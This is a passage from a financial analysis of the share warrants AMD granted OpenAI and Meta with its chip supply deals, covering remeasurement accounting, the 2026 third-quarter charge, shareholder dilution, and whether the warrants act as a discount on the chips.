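A manufacturer grants a customer a warrant to buy 100 shares at one cent each. Each warrant share has a fair value of $20 on the grant date, so the warrant is worth $2,000. The customer buys ten machines for $1,000 each and earns ten shares with each machine. Those ten shares are worth $200, so the manufacturer books each sale at $800.

If the warrant counts as equity, then after selling ten machines the manufacturer has received $10,000 in cash and booked $8,000 of revenue, whatever has happened to its stock price.

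Now suppose the warrant is a liability. After two machines, the customer has earned 20 shares, and the manufacturer has a liability of $400. By the end of the quarter, the value of each share has risen to $50, making the 20 shares worth $1,000, so the manufacturer books a further $600 charge. The table continues the example with a third machine and a fall in the share value to $10.

| Event | Value per share | Shares earned so far | Revenue booked | Further charge or gain | Liability afterwards |
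|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines 1 and 2 sold | $20 | 20 | $1,600 | None | $400 |
| Share value rises | $50 | 20 | None | $600 charge | $1,000 |
| Machine 3 sold | $50 | 30 | $800 | $300 charge | $1,500 |
| Share value falls | $10 | 30 | None | $1,200 gain | $300 |

The manufacturer booked a $300 charge on the third machine even though the share value didn't change that quarter. It had promised ten more shares, now worth $500, and could deduct only $200 of that from revenue. As long as the share value stays above $20, every new sale adds such a charge. A supplier whose stock has risen a lot since the grant can therefore expect larger charges as it ships more goods, even in a quarter when its stock price doesn't change.

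The fall to $10 more than reverses the earlier charges. The manufacturer has booked $900 of charges and $1,200 of gains, a net gain of $300. The $600 it deducted from revenue remains, so the total cost is $300, the value of 30 shares at $10 each.

The result is the same if the shares vest only when the customer has bought all ten machines. After two machines the customer would have no vested shares, but a manufacturer that expected it to buy all ten would still book one-fifth of the cost. This is how AMD could report a charge in a quarter when no shares had vested.

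Remeasurement lowers a company's profit when its share price rises and raises it when the price falls, because the shares promised to the customer are more expensive to give away at $50 than at $20. Most of the movement comes from the stock market, so profit in a single quarter becomes a poor guide to how the business is doing. Companies don't remeasure equity warrants, which avoids this problem but leaves the cost in the accounts at a price that may be years out of date.

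A share-price target makes the swings larger. In the earlier example, the warrant was worth $64 when the share traded at $100. If the share rises 60% to $160 and meets the target, the warrant rises 150% to about $160. If the share falls to $60 on the day that determines whether the target is met, the warrant is worth nothing.

### Amazon's warrants in Plug Power

Plug Power, an American maker of hydrogen fuel cells, was an extreme case of this in 2020. Amazon used Plug Power's fuel cells to power warehouse forklifts. In April 2017, Plug Power granted Amazon a warrant for up to 55.3 million shares. Some vested immediately, and the rest were to vest in batches as Amazon paid Plug Power up to $600 million. Plug Power deducted the warrant's cost from its revenue, and the deductions were small for the first few years.

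The early batches had an exercise price of about $1.19 a share. By the end of 2020 Plug Power's stock was trading above $30. In 2017 the companies had agreed to set the exercise price for the last 20.4 million shares later, at 90% of the average market price when the earlier batches finished vesting. Those batches finished vesting in November 2020, so Plug Power had to value the last shares when its stock was already far higher than in 2017.

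On 31 December 2020, Plug Power waived the vesting conditions that Amazon had not yet met. Because Amazon no longer had to make further purchases, Plug Power had no future sales over which to spread the remaining cost, so it deducted about $400 million from revenue at once. Its revenue for all of 2020 was about minus $100 million, although customers had bought and paid for its products as usual.

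AMD is less exposed to this problem. It fixed the exercise price at one cent from the start, and under the current rules a later rise in its stock price does not reduce revenue if the grant-date value is already set. But the waiver is a relevant precedent. If AMD and a customer agreed to drop a purchase milestone, AMD might have to book the remaining cost of that tranche immediately.

### What AMD discloses about its own policy

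In its annual filing for 2025, AMD described OpenAI's warrant and reported that it had "no impact to our financial statements" for the year. The description does not include a fair value or classify the warrant as equity or a liability.

In the common stock note of its June 2026 report, AMD wrote that it will classify both warrants as liabilities until they meet "certain conditions for equity classification". It therefore remeasures their value every quarter, though this may stop before the warrants expire. If AMD moves a warrant into equity, it updates the value one last time, and later changes in its share price no longer affect its profit through that warrant.

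AMD did not identify the conditions. They could relate to the blacked-out exercise conditions, the share-price tests, or something else in the contracts, but the note does not give enough information to tell which. AMD also did not name the valuation model, publish its assumptions, or explain which purchase milestones it considers probable. The last omission may matter most, because AMD's view of the five optional gigawatts determines how much cost it books and when. AMD presumably considers the first milestone probable, since both customers have committed to the first gigawatt.

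The June report also doesn't specify where in the income statement AMD will put changes in the warrants' value. According to the report, AMD treats its guarantees of data-centre leases for business partners as derivatives and books changes in their value under "Other income (expense), net", below operating profit. It may handle the warrants the same way.

The warrants had no effect on AMD's accounts in the first half of 2026, even though its stock had risen a great deal since it signed with OpenAI. This would happen if the liability builds up only as AMD ships the relevant chips, because there is nothing to remeasure before the first shipments. Colliander, citing Reuters, also links the timing to the start of deliveries. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) describes the charge as a fair-value adjustment that leaves free cash flow unchanged.

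Spreading the cost makes a large difference. International Business Times put the market value of all 320 million shares at roughly $155 billion, based on AMD's share price on 3 November. The warrants' fair value would be lower because of the share-price targets, but if AMD had to book all of it at once, the liability could still exceed the company's entire shareholders' equity, which was $67.2 billion in June.

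The warrants also bring more guesswork into AMD's accounts. Companies sort fair values into three levels. Level 1 uses quoted market prices, Level 2 uses other market data, and Level 3 depends on important assumptions that outsiders can't observe. In June, AMD held $12.96 billion of assets that it regularly measures at fair value, with only $26 million in Level 3. AMD had not yet put the warrants into any level. Outsiders can look up AMD's share price, but they can't check the value AMD puts on the warrants without the vesting schedules and its forecasts of how many chips OpenAI and Meta will buy.

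## The $1.1 billion charge in AMD's third-quarter accounts

AMD recorded a non-cash charge of $1,097 million for the quarter that ended on 26 September 2026. Blackwood describes it as a change in the fair value of customer warrant liabilities, so it is a remeasurement loss and does not include any discount AMD deducted from its chip sales. The charge equals 66 cents per diluted share, counting AMD's existing shares and those it is likely to issue to employees.

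Apart from the warrants, AMD had a very good quarter. Revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13,377 million. Operating income, the profit from AMD's business before interest, investments and tax, more than doubled to $2,832 million. Net income under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, was $2,428 million, or $1.46 a share. Operating income grew 42% from the previous quarter, but net income grew only 6%, mainly because of the warrant charge.

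### Which line contains the charge

AMD almost certainly booked the charge below operating income, alongside interest and investment gains.

The evidence is indirect. AMD publishes an adjusted operating income that excludes employee shares, amortisation (the gradual write-off of technology and customer relationships acquired with other companies) and a few smaller costs. In the third quarter, this figure was $1,091 million higher than GAAP operating income. In its results release for the June quarter, AMD (2026) reported gaps of $1,104 million for the second quarter and $1,064 million for the first, and neither quarter had a warrant charge. If AMD had included $1,097 million of warrant costs in third-quarter operating expenses, they would have accounted for the entire gap, leaving nothing for employee shares and amortisation, which had each cost about $500 million in the June quarter.

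AMD most likely recorded the charge under "Other income (expense), net", where it already books gains and losses on its investments. If so, the charge did not affect AMD's gross margin, its operating income or the profit it reports for its data-centre business.

### Whether AMD also reduced its revenue

The revenue rules also required AMD to deduct the grant-date value of the shares from its chip revenue as it shipped the chips. The $13,377 million is net revenue, so it reflects any such deduction.

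AMD's share buybacks allow a rough estimate of the deduction from revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, when it granted Meta's warrant, AMD bought back 1.1 million shares for $221 million, or about $200 each. Suppose a warrant share was worth $200 on the grant date and $600 at the end of September. For each share the customers earned, AMD would deduct $200 from revenue and book a further charge of $400. A charge of $1,097 million would then imply a deduction of about $550 million, or 4% of the quarter's revenue.

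The true deduction was probably smaller, because the share-price targets shift part of the cost from the deduction into the later charge.

AMD also doesn't seem to have added a discount of this kind back to its adjusted earnings. In its June release, revenue is the same in the GAAP and adjusted results. If employee shares and amortisation cost about as much in the third quarter as AMD's June accounts suggest, they alone would account for nearly all of the gap between GAAP and adjusted operating income. So adjusted earnings probably leave out the rise in the warrants' value since the grant, but are still reduced by the original discount.

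### From $1.46 to $2.09 a share

AMD's adjusted earnings were $3,471 million, or $2.09 a share. The warrant charge was 66 cents a share, more than the 63-cent difference between adjusted and GAAP earnings, because AMD's other adjustments nearly cancel each other out. The table compares the third quarter with the second.

| | Second quarter, $ million | Per share | Third quarter, $ million | Per share |
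|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP net income | 2,297 | $1.38 | 2,428 | $1.46 |
| Add employee shares, amortisation and other operating items | 1,104 | $0.66 | 1,091 | $0.66 |
| Add warrant charge | 0 | $0.00 | 1,097 | $0.66 |
| Subtract investment gains, tax and other items | −641 | −$0.38 | −1,145 | −$0.69 |
| Adjusted net income | 2,760 | $1.66 | 3,471 | $2.09 |

The $1,145 million remains after the other adjustments. In the second quarter, the same row consisted mainly of $483 million of gains on long-term investments and $161 million of tax. AMD removes investment gains from adjusted earnings because they come from its stakes in other companies.

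AMD includes a tax adjustment because it lists the other items before tax. Without the warrant charge and the other costs, its taxable profit would have been higher, so it recalculates its tax at a flat rate, which is 13% for 2026. The 66 cents is also before tax. At 13%, the warrant charge would reduce earnings by about 57 cents a share after tax, although the actual tax effect under GAAP may differ.

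The 13% rate also gives an estimate of AMD's third-quarter investment gains. At that rate, adjusted net income of $3,471 million implies adjusted pre-tax profit of about $3,990 million. Subtracting the operating items and the warrant charge leaves a pre-tax profit of about $1,800 million, which is less than the net income AMD reported, so investment gains, or something similar, must have made up the difference. They exceeded AMD's tax bill by about $620 million, and if AMD's GAAP tax rate was close to the previous quarter's 9.8%, they came to almost $900 million. These gains offset most of the warrant charge in GAAP profit.

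### Two other figures for the warrants

Reports have also mentioned a warrant figure of $1.18 billion in AMD's cash-flow statement, about $80 million more than the charge. Like the entry for employee shares, this figure is not a cash payment. The reason for the difference is unclear. The cash-flow statement in a quarterly filing covers the whole year to date, but the warrants had no effect on AMD's accounts in the first half, so the longer period can't explain it.

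Alta Densidad's *AMD ofrece acciones a OpenAI y Meta para asegurar las ventas* (2026) gives the charge as $1.07 billion. This is probably a slip, since the other reports give $1,097 million or round it to $1.1 billion.

### Why the charge began with the MI450 shipments

AMD's stock had already risen sharply before the third quarter. On 8 July, less than two weeks after the June quarter ended, it closed at $517.41, according to the stock-data site Equibles, more than two and a half times what AMD had paid per share in its buybacks a few months earlier. Yet AMD booked nothing for the warrants in the June quarter.

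The liability seems to build up only as AMD ships chips, so the company had nothing to remeasure until the third quarter. For the warrant shares tied to the first MI450 chips, it then had to book the whole rise in value since the grant at once, including the part before July.

AMD's quarters end on Saturdays, so the relevant share prices are from the Fridays before, 26 June and 25 September. The table gives prices from around those dates and from some later dates.

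| Date in 2026 | AMD share price | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $200 | Average buyback price in the quarter of Meta's grant |
| 8 July | $517.41 | Shortly after the June quarter |
| 21 September | $615.52 | Monday of the last week of the September quarter |
| 30 October | $504.80 | After a one-day fall of 10.88% |
| 2 November | $466.84 | Day before the results |
| 3 November | About $484 | Day of the results |
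| 24 November | About $454 | Implied by a news report |

AMD's stock was probably still around $600 on 25 September, four days after its record close, though its price can move a lot in a few days.

At a charge of $400 per share, $1,097 million corresponds to about 2.7 million warrant shares, less than 1% of the 320 million. If AMD spread each customer's shares evenly over six gigawatts, customers would earn that many by taking about a tenth of a gigawatt of chips. AMD has not published the distribution, so the actual quantity of chips could be quite different. But the estimate is consistent with AMD's statements that production was still at an early stage.

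### Why the charges could grow

Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, told analysts on 3 November that she expected the quarterly revaluations to increase, according to Colliander, who cites Seeking Alpha. Under the accounting rules, they would increase if AMD ships more chips and its stock stays well above its price on the grant date.

AMD expects shipments to rise quickly. 东方财富网 reports that the company forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion and expects its data-centre AI business to bring in more revenue than server processors that quarter.

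The later charges could be far larger than the first. If the tranches were equal, a full gigawatt for each customer would account for about 53 million warrant shares. If those shares had risen in value by $400 each, the charges would total about $21 billion, compared with the $3.7 billion of net income AMD reported for the first half of 2026. That total is illustrative, and the actual sum could be much lower if AMD put fewer shares in the first tranches or its stock stayed below its September level. AMD could also stop remeasuring the warrants before then if they meet its conditions for equity classification.

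### What could turn the charge into a gain

The share price has since moved in the other direction. Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*, valued each customer's 160 million shares at about $72.6 billion on 24 November, which implies a price of about $454 a share.

Suppose AMD's stock is at $454 when the fourth quarter ends on 26 December. On the 2.7 million warrant shares already in the liability, AMD would book a gain of $146 each, or about $400 million. But it would also book a charge of $254 on every share the customers earned during the quarter, the difference between $454 and the assumed grant-date value of $200. The result depends on how many chips AMD ships:

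- If the customers earned fewer than about 1.6 million new shares, AMD would report a net gain.
- If they earned about 5.9 million, slightly more than twice as many as in the third quarter, the charge would again be about $1.1 billion.

A net gain looks unlikely unless deliveries stall or the stock falls much further. If the customers earned twice as many shares as in the third quarter, AMD's stock would have to end December below about $333 for the gain to exceed the new charges. That threshold is approximate because the price targets make the warrants' value move more than the stock.

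AMD's reported profit would also rise if it decided that a customer would probably miss a purchase milestone, even though losing a large chip order would be bad for its shareholders.

### Whether adjusted earnings should leave the charge out

AMD argues in its results releases that adjusted earnings make quarters easier to compare because they exclude items it does not consider indicative of its core operating performance. The warrant charge fits that description fairly well, since it uses no cash and its size depends heavily on AMD's share price on the last day of the quarter, a Friday in September. If the quarter had ended on 2 November, with the stock at the $466.84 that EconoTimes reported, the same chip sales would have produced a charge about a third smaller.

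The charge also depends on how the warrants are classified in the accounts. If AMD had been able to classify them as equity from the start, it would have booked no remeasurement loss, even though OpenAI and Meta could receive the same shares. AMD removes investment gains as well as items that reduce its profit.

The objection is that AMD used the shares to win the sales, a purpose that AMD and OpenAI stated in the warrant. Adjusted earnings therefore include the profit on the chips but leave out a large part of what AMD gave its customers for buying them. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that he thought the incentives had played a role in some of the sales, according to Colliander. O'Donnell considered pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia more important. But if the incentives helped at all, their cost belongs in any estimate of what AMD earns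 from these customers.

The lack of a cash payment is a weak reason to ignore the cost, as it is with employee share options. The charge is also recurring, since Hu expects the revaluations to grow.

The difference is large enough to change how profitable the AI business looks. AMD's data-centre business reported operating income of $2,882 million in the third quarter, 34% of its revenue. If AMD had charged the $1,097 million to that business, the margin would have been 21%. The lower figure may be too harsh, since the charge reflects a share price close to its record, but the 34% margin leaves out the increase in the shares' value entirely.

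For now, AMD's adjusted earnings per share leave out both the warrant charge and the new shares. Its third-quarter earnings imply about 1,662 million diluted shares, almost the same as the 1,659 million in the June quarter, so the count cannot include the 320 million warrant shares. Companies that exclude share-based costs from adjusted earnings can often argue that investors still see the effect in a higher share count, which lowers earnings per share, but AMD can't yet argue this about the warrants.

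AMD's argument about the share price should become stronger in later quarters. In the third quarter, AMD had no earlier liability to remeasure, so the whole charge came from shares tied to chips it had just shipped. The charge was the increase in those shares' value since AMD promised them, which is a cost of the quarter's sales even if the stock market determined its size. From the fourth quarter on, the charge will also include changes in the value of shares from earlier shipments, which have little to do with how AMD's business performed in that quarter.

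Blackwood recommends using the GAAP and adjusted figures together. That would be easier if AMD reported how much of each charge comes from new shipments and how much from older ones. Investors could then count the part from new shipments as a cost of selling chips and decide for themselves how to treat the rest.

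## How much of AMD the two customers could own

Each new share AMD issues to OpenAI or Meta under the warrants also makes every existing share a smaller fraction of the company. No profit figure includes this effect, which is called dilution.

### Where the one-sixth comes from

AMD had 1,632 million shares outstanding on 29 July 2026, according to AMD, and 1,656 million on 18 November. With 1,640 million as a round number between the two, the calculation is:

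320 / 1,640 = 19.5% of the old total

320 / (1,640 + 320) = 320 / 1,960 = 16.3% of the new total

The first percentage is how much AMD's share count would grow. The second is the portion of the company that OpenAI and Meta would own, which is roughly the one-sixth given in Colliander. An investor who now holds 1% of AMD, or 16.4 million shares, would keep the same number of shares but own 0.84% of the company.

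OpenAI and Meta's combined percentage falls slightly as AMD issues shares for other reasons. AMD gave about 15 million shares to the sellers of World Labs, an AI company it acquired, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026). On the November count, Scott puts the two customers' 320 million shares at 19.3% of AMD's total before they are issued and 16.2% after. In June, AMD could still issue 107 million shares under its employee plan. If it issued all of those and the customers' 320 million on top of 1,640 million existing shares, the two customers would own about 15.5%.

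### Why reports in 2025 gave OpenAI 10%

When AMD announced the OpenAI deal, AMD gave the size of the warrant as a number of shares, and news reports turned it into a percentage. Daily Sabah's *AMD inks supply deal with OpenAI, gives it option for 10% stake* (2025) put AMD's share count at 1.62 billion, and 160 million is 9.9% of that. (The article also gives the exercise price as $1 instead of one cent.)

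If OpenAI had bought all 160 million shares under its warrant, AMD's total would have risen to 1,780 million shares, and OpenAI would have owned 9.0% of them. Dividing by the old total of 1,620 million gives 9.9%, which overstates the stake because it leaves out the new shares. AMD has since granted Meta a warrant of the same size, so OpenAI's stake would be 8.2% if both customers bought all their shares.

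OpenAI and Meta may well buy less. The table is based on 1,640 million existing shares. Its last four rows assume that each warrant has six equal tranches, one per gigawatt, because the real sizes are not public.

| What the customers earn and buy | OpenAI | Meta | Existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI everything, Meta nothing | 8.9% | 0% | 91.1% |
| Both everything | 8.2% | 8.2% | 83.7% |
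| One gigawatt's shares each | 1.6% | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| Three gigawatts' shares each | 4.4% | 4.4% | 91.1% |
| Five gigawatts' shares each | 7.0% | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| OpenAI six gigawatts' shares, Meta one | 8.8% | 1.5% | 89.8% |

The row with five gigawatts each also applies if both customers buy the full six gigawatts each but AMD's share price doesn't reach the $600 target for the last tranche.

### What the shares are worth

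At AMD's closing price of about $484 on 3 November 2026, the 320 million shares were worth about $155 billion. They were worth $145 billion on 23 November, when the stock closed at $453.46, and would have been worth $197 billion at the record close of $615.52 in September. OpenAI and Meta would pay $3.2 million in total for the shares at any of these prices.

The warrants are worth less than the market value of the shares they cover, because OpenAI and Meta get the shares only if they buy the chips and meet the other conditions.

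Suppose a tranche contains 20 million shares, worth $9.1 billion at $453.46. If OpenAI has a 50% chance of meeting every condition, and AMD would trade at $600 in that case, the tranche has an expected value of $6 billion:

0.5 × $600 × 20 million = $6 billion

The present value is lower still, because OpenAI has to wait for the shares and the outcome is risky. The 50% figure is invented, and outsiders have little basis for a better estimate.

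The $155 billion figure also depends on AMD's stock staying at $484 after the company issues 320 million more shares. At that price, AMD's existing 1,640 million shares are worth $794 billion. If investors had ignored the warrants and AMD got nothing of value for the new shares, that $794 billion would be divided among 1,960 million shares, making each worth $405 and the customers' 320 million shares worth $130 billion. But investors have known about both warrants for months, so the stock price presumably already reflects some of the dilution.

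### The break-even test

Dilution leaves existing shareholders no worse off if the deals raise AMD's value enough that their smaller combined stake is worth at least as much as the whole company would have been otherwise.

Let W be AMD's value without the deals, and V its value with them after both customers have bought all their shares. Existing shareholders then own 1,640 / 1,960 of the company, so they break even when

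V × 1,640 / 1,960 = W

V = 1.195 × W

AMD therefore has to be worth at least 19.5% more than it would have been. The $3.2 million the customers pay is too small to affect the result.

If AMD would have been worth $500 billion without the deals, its existing shareholders break even when the deals raise its value to about $598 billion. At that value, OpenAI and Meta own shares worth $98 billion, which is the entire gain. If the deals raise AMD's value to $700 billion, the two customers have $114 billion, more than half of the $200 billion gain, and existing shareholders have $586 billion, a gain of $86 billion.

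The extra profit AMD would need to add $98 billion of value depends on how investors price its earnings. Scott puts the share price at 94 times the past year's earnings. At that multiple, AMD would need about $1 billion more profit a year. At an assumed multiple of 25, which would be more ordinary for a mature company, it would need $3.9 billion more a year.

If the customers earn fewer shares, AMD's value doesn't have to rise as much to offset the dilution. Assuming equal tranches and a purchase of one gigawatt by each customer, AMD would issue 53 million shares and would need to be worth only 3.3% more. This is an advantage of linking the shares to purchases, since AMD issues few shares if the customers don't buy much.

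### Why nobody can observe the answer

V will eventually be visible in AMD's stock price, but W won't, because there is no second AMD that turned the deals down.

AMD's stock closed about 24% higher on 6 October 2025, the day of the OpenAI announcement. Investors knew the size of the warrant by then, so the higher share price already reflected the dilution they expected. They evidently thought the deal was worth much more than the shares AMD was offering.

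Investors learned on the same morning in October 2025 that OpenAI wanted up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and that AMD was giving it shares. If OpenAI would have ordered three gigawatts without a warrant, existing shareholders should compare the actual deal with that smaller order, but no stock price shows what AMD would have been worth in that case. Investors' forecasts at the time could also turn out to be wrong.

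Scott argues that dilution hurts existing shareholders only when AMD is also doing well, because the customers get the shares only if they make large purchases and AMD's stock price rises. This is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't show whether the deals were worth it. AMD's stock could reach $600 for other reasons, such as its server processors or greater investor interest in chipmakers. If the stock would have reached $700 without the deals, shareholders are worse off at $600, even though AMD has met its highest price target.

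Other buyers may also have trusted AMD's racks more because OpenAI and Meta chose them. An assessment of the deals should count some of those buyers' orders as a benefit, but it is hard to know how many.

My best reading of this test is that it turns on how many chips the two customers would have bought anyway.

Bob O'Donnell thinks pent-up demand mattered more than the incentives. If he is right, OpenAI and Meta might have bought a fair number of AMD's chips without the warrants, which would make the 19.5% stake harder to justify.

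### When the new shares enter earnings per share

AMD's diluted share count for the June quarter included 27 million shares that employees were likely to receive, but no warrant shares.

Under US accounting rules, a company includes shares like these in its diluted count only when the holder would be entitled to them if the deadline for meeting the conditions were the last day of the quarter. Half a gigawatt of deliveries therefore adds no shares, although AMD already books part of the warrant's cost as it ships those chips. If a tranche's price target depends on the current stock price, its shares could enter the count one quarter and drop out the next.

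Once a tranche qualifies, nearly all of its shares enter AMD's diluted share count. Under the accounting rules, AMD calculates that count as if it spent the exercise payment on buying back its own stock. At $484 a share, the $3.2 million payment for all 320 million shares would buy back about 6,600, and the rest would remain in the count. Once a customer has met every condition, the warrant's shares also enter the basic count, even if the customer hasn't exercised it, because the payment is so small.

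Adding all 320 million shares to AMD's third-quarter share count would have reduced adjusted earnings from $2.09 a share to $1.75. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because by the time those shares were issued AMD would also have the profit from up to 12 gigawatts of chips.

The warrants also raise the profit AMD needs to meet its long-term earnings target. In AMD's *2025 Annual Report*, chief executive Lisa Su set a target of more than $20 in annual earnings per share within three to five years. Earning $20 per share would require $33.2 billion of profit with 1,662 million diluted shares, or $39.6 billion with all the warrant shares added.

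### What share buybacks could offset

AMD can reduce its share count by buying its own stock. At the end of June, its board had authorised another $9.2 billion of buybacks. At $484 a share, this would pay for 19 million shares, about 6% of the 320 million that OpenAI and Meta could receive under the warrants.

Buying back as many shares as the warrants could add would cost AMD $155 billion at about $485 a share, or $192 billion at $600. AMD had $13.1 billion of cash and short-term investments in June, and its operations had generated $5.3 billion in six months. At that rate, it would take more than 14 years to generate $155 billion, although cash flow may grow quickly if the AI business does. AMD also needs cash for other things, including up to $5 billion of investments it committed to after the June quarter.

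In the first half of 2026, AMD bought back 1.1 million shares and issued about 4 million to employees, so its buybacks didn't offset the employee shares, let alone those it could issue under the warrants.

Buybacks also restore only investors' percentage stakes. If AMD spent $155 billion to bring the share count back to 1,640 million, it would in effect be paying cash for the customers' shares. The remaining investors would own the same fractions as before, but of a company with $155 billion less cash.

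### Votes and influence

Even after exercising their warrants in full, OpenAI and Meta would each have 8.2% of the votes, too few to elect directors or block a merger alone. Their share of the votes cast would be somewhat higher, because many shareholders don't vote. If both customers voted all their shares and the owners of three-quarters of the other shares voted, the two would together cast about 21% of the votes.

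The published text of the warrants, in AMD for OpenAI and AMD for Meta, gives neither company a board seat or a veto. It also doesn't limit how they vote or include a standstill, which is a promise not to buy more shares or seek control. Meta could therefore buy more AMD stock on the market. The unpublished supply agreements might contain such limits.

AMD's largest shareholders in recent years have been the index fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock, with very roughly 8% to 9% each. The warrants would dilute those stakes to around 7%, so OpenAI and Meta could become AMD's two largest shareholders. Like index funds, they would want AMD's stock to rise, but as customers they would also want cheap chips and early deliveries. Microsoft or Oracle might worry about a competitor with 8% of the votes when AMD can't make enough chips for everyone.

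US securities law requires investors to disclose stakes above 5%, and it counts shares they can acquire within 60 days. This probably explains the wording of AMD's 18 November statement that it did not expect either warrant to become exercisable in the next 60 days. Stricter rules apply above 10%, including one that makes investors hand over profits from buying and selling within six months. Neither customer would reach 10% with its warrant shares alone, but Meta's warrant requires AMD to help with board approvals under those rules if they ever apply to Meta.

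AMD's shareholders did not vote on the warrants. Nasdaq, where AMD is listed, generally requires a vote when a company privately issues 20% or more of its existing shares below the market price. Each warrant covers about 10% of AMD's existing shares, and the two together cover just under 20%. AMD has not said whether the limit influenced the number of shares.

### Antitrust review

Almost any tranche would be large enough to require an antitrust filing. The threshold in 2026 is a little over $130 million, or fewer than 300,000 AMD shares at $484 each. Passive investors with up to 10% of a company are exempt, but OpenAI and Meta might struggle to qualify, since both are major AMD customers and design their own AI chips.

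The authorities could ask whether a customer might use its stake to get chips ahead of its rivals or to learn about those rivals' orders. If they objected, both contracts would require the companies to make a serious effort to win approval, but neither company would have to sell a business or accept restrictions on how it operates. The authorities could therefore still block a purchase.

### Selling the shares

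Neither warrant requires the customer to hold its shares for a minimum period. On 23 November, AMD registered 336.9 million shares for resale by their holders, including all 320 million warrant shares. The registration creates no new shares, and EconoTimes notes that the proceeds of any sale would go to the holders. Registration shortens the delay between receiving the shares and selling them to the public. OpenAI's registration agreement (AMD, 2025) lets it join AMD's own share offerings only when AMD has no such registration in force.

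OpenAI has a clear reason to sell. Daily Sabah cites media reports that it used up $2.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $4.3 billion. If the tranches are equal, its first 26.7 million shares would bring in about $12 billion at the 23 November price, provided that selling them didn't push the price down. Meta depends less on the money because it has its advertising business.

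If OpenAI sold all its AMD shares to ordinary investors, it would give up its votes and much of its interest in AMD's success. Existing shareholders would be just as diluted, because the shares would still exist.

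## Whether the warrants are a discount on the chips

The simplest reason to call the warrants a discount is that OpenAI would recover part of what it had paid for the chips if it sold its AMD shares as soon as it got them. OpenAI and Meta get the shares only by buying chips, and they pay one cent for each share, which is worth hundreds of dollars. The real price of the chips is therefore the invoiced price minus the value of the shares.

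Commentators made this argument from the start. In October 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom* called OpenAI's warrant "effectively a rebate" and said it would not hurt AMD's reported margin. The claim about the margin is only partly right, because the deduction from revenue lowers it, though the later rise in the shares' value does not affect it.

### The tax clause

In the tax clause of AMD's warrant for OpenAI, the two companies agree to treat the deal as "a sales discount or allowance" on the products for US federal and state income tax, and not to treat the warrant as payment for services. Neither company may take a different position on its taxes unless the law requires it.

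OpenAI has a tax reason to prefer this wording. Shares that a company receives for services normally count as income. A discount normally lowers the buyer's recorded cost of the goods, so OpenAI would pay the tax gradually, through smaller deductions as the chips lose value. The clause is therefore weaker evidence of a discount than it looks, though the companies would have to defend their position in an audit.

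Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, has made the shares sound a little more like payment for work. Kiplinger's *AMD Stock Surges on OpenAI Deal* quotes her as saying that OpenAI has to do "a lot of work" to make the deployments succeed, and that AMD wanted it to be "motivated". Most of that work helps OpenAI run its own models, but some will improve AMD's software for everyone. If AMD would otherwise have paid for that help, the discount on the chips is somewhat smaller than the value of the shares.

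### What the customers pay per gigawatt

AMD has not published the price of the chips. On AMD's (2026) call about the Meta deal, finance chief Jean Hu put it at "significant double digit billions" per gigawatt, which means at least $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reports that Su declined to be more specific.

Press estimates of the Meta contract from February 2026 differ by $40 billion or more:

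- Reuters put it at up to $60 billion over five years, in a story that also ran as Khaleej Times' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026).
- Fortune (2026) thought it could exceed $100 billion, and the headline of SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026) has the same figure.
- *Story Stocks*, a market commentary on Briefing.com, gave a range of $60 billion to $100 billion over five years.

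Spread over six gigawatts, the two figures come to $10 billion and $16.7 billion per gigawatt. The Reuters figure is a maximum, so it puts Meta at the bottom of Hu's range. The higher estimate fits her word "significant" better.

The figures for OpenAI are vaguer. According to Kiplinger, Su told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that the deal would bring in tens of billions of dollars over five years. Reuters' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI, shares surge over 34%* (2025) reported tens of billions a year, which would be at least $100 billion over five years. On the November 2025 results call, AMD (2025) mentioned "well over $100 billion" over the next few years. If all of that came from OpenAI, it would be more than $16.7 billion per gigawatt, but Reuters' October coverage attributes the $100 billion to OpenAI and other new customers together.

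The price of AMD's Helios racks suggests a higher number, about $25 billion per gigawatt, if each rack and its cooling draw 200 kilowatts. That includes server processors and networking equipment, whereas Su said her range was for "let's call it the GPUs". (The Reuters commentary also assumes costs of $50 billion per gigawatt, but that presumably covers the whole data centre.)

### How large the discount is

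If each gigawatt earns one-sixth of a customer's shares, it earns 26.7 million of them. The discount is then

26.7 million × AMD's share price / invoice per gigawatt

The table gives the result for three possible invoices.

| AMD share price | Value of the shares per gigawatt | Invoice of $10 billion | Invoice of $16.7 billion | Invoice of $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $165, before the OpenAI deal | $4.4 billion | 44% | 26% | 18% |
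| $197, before the Meta deal | $5.2 billion | 52% | 31% | 21% |
| $484, on 3 November 2026 | $12.9 billion | 129% | 77% | 52% |
| $600, the last price target | $16.0 billion | 160% | 96% | 64% |

A discount above 100% means that the customer gets the chips free and something extra for taking them.

These percentages are probably too high, especially in the first two rows, because they include the full value of shares the customers might never get. AMD may also have already deducted the warrants from its revenue figures. If $10 billion were the revenue after deducting $4.4 billion, the invoice would be $14.4 billion and the discount 31% instead of 44%.

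### Why the discount grew after the deals

An ordinary rebate is a sum of money or a percentage of the price, but AMD promised its customers a fixed number of shares. When AMD's stock tripled, the value of those shares tripled too, while the price of the chips presumably did not. If the chips cost $10 billion per gigawatt, the shares are worth as much as the chips once the stock reaches $375, which it had passed by July 2026. If they cost $16.7 billion, the stock has to reach $625, and it closed less than $10 below that in September.

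The share-price targets make the discount grow faster than the stock. A standard option formula gives a rough value for a share that the holder receives only if the price is above a target on the last day:

V = S × N(d), where d = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

Here S is today's share price, K the target price, T the number of years left, r the interest rate and σ the stock's volatility, a measure of how much its price moves in a year. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. The formula multiplies today's share price by a fraction that gets smaller the further the target is above that price.

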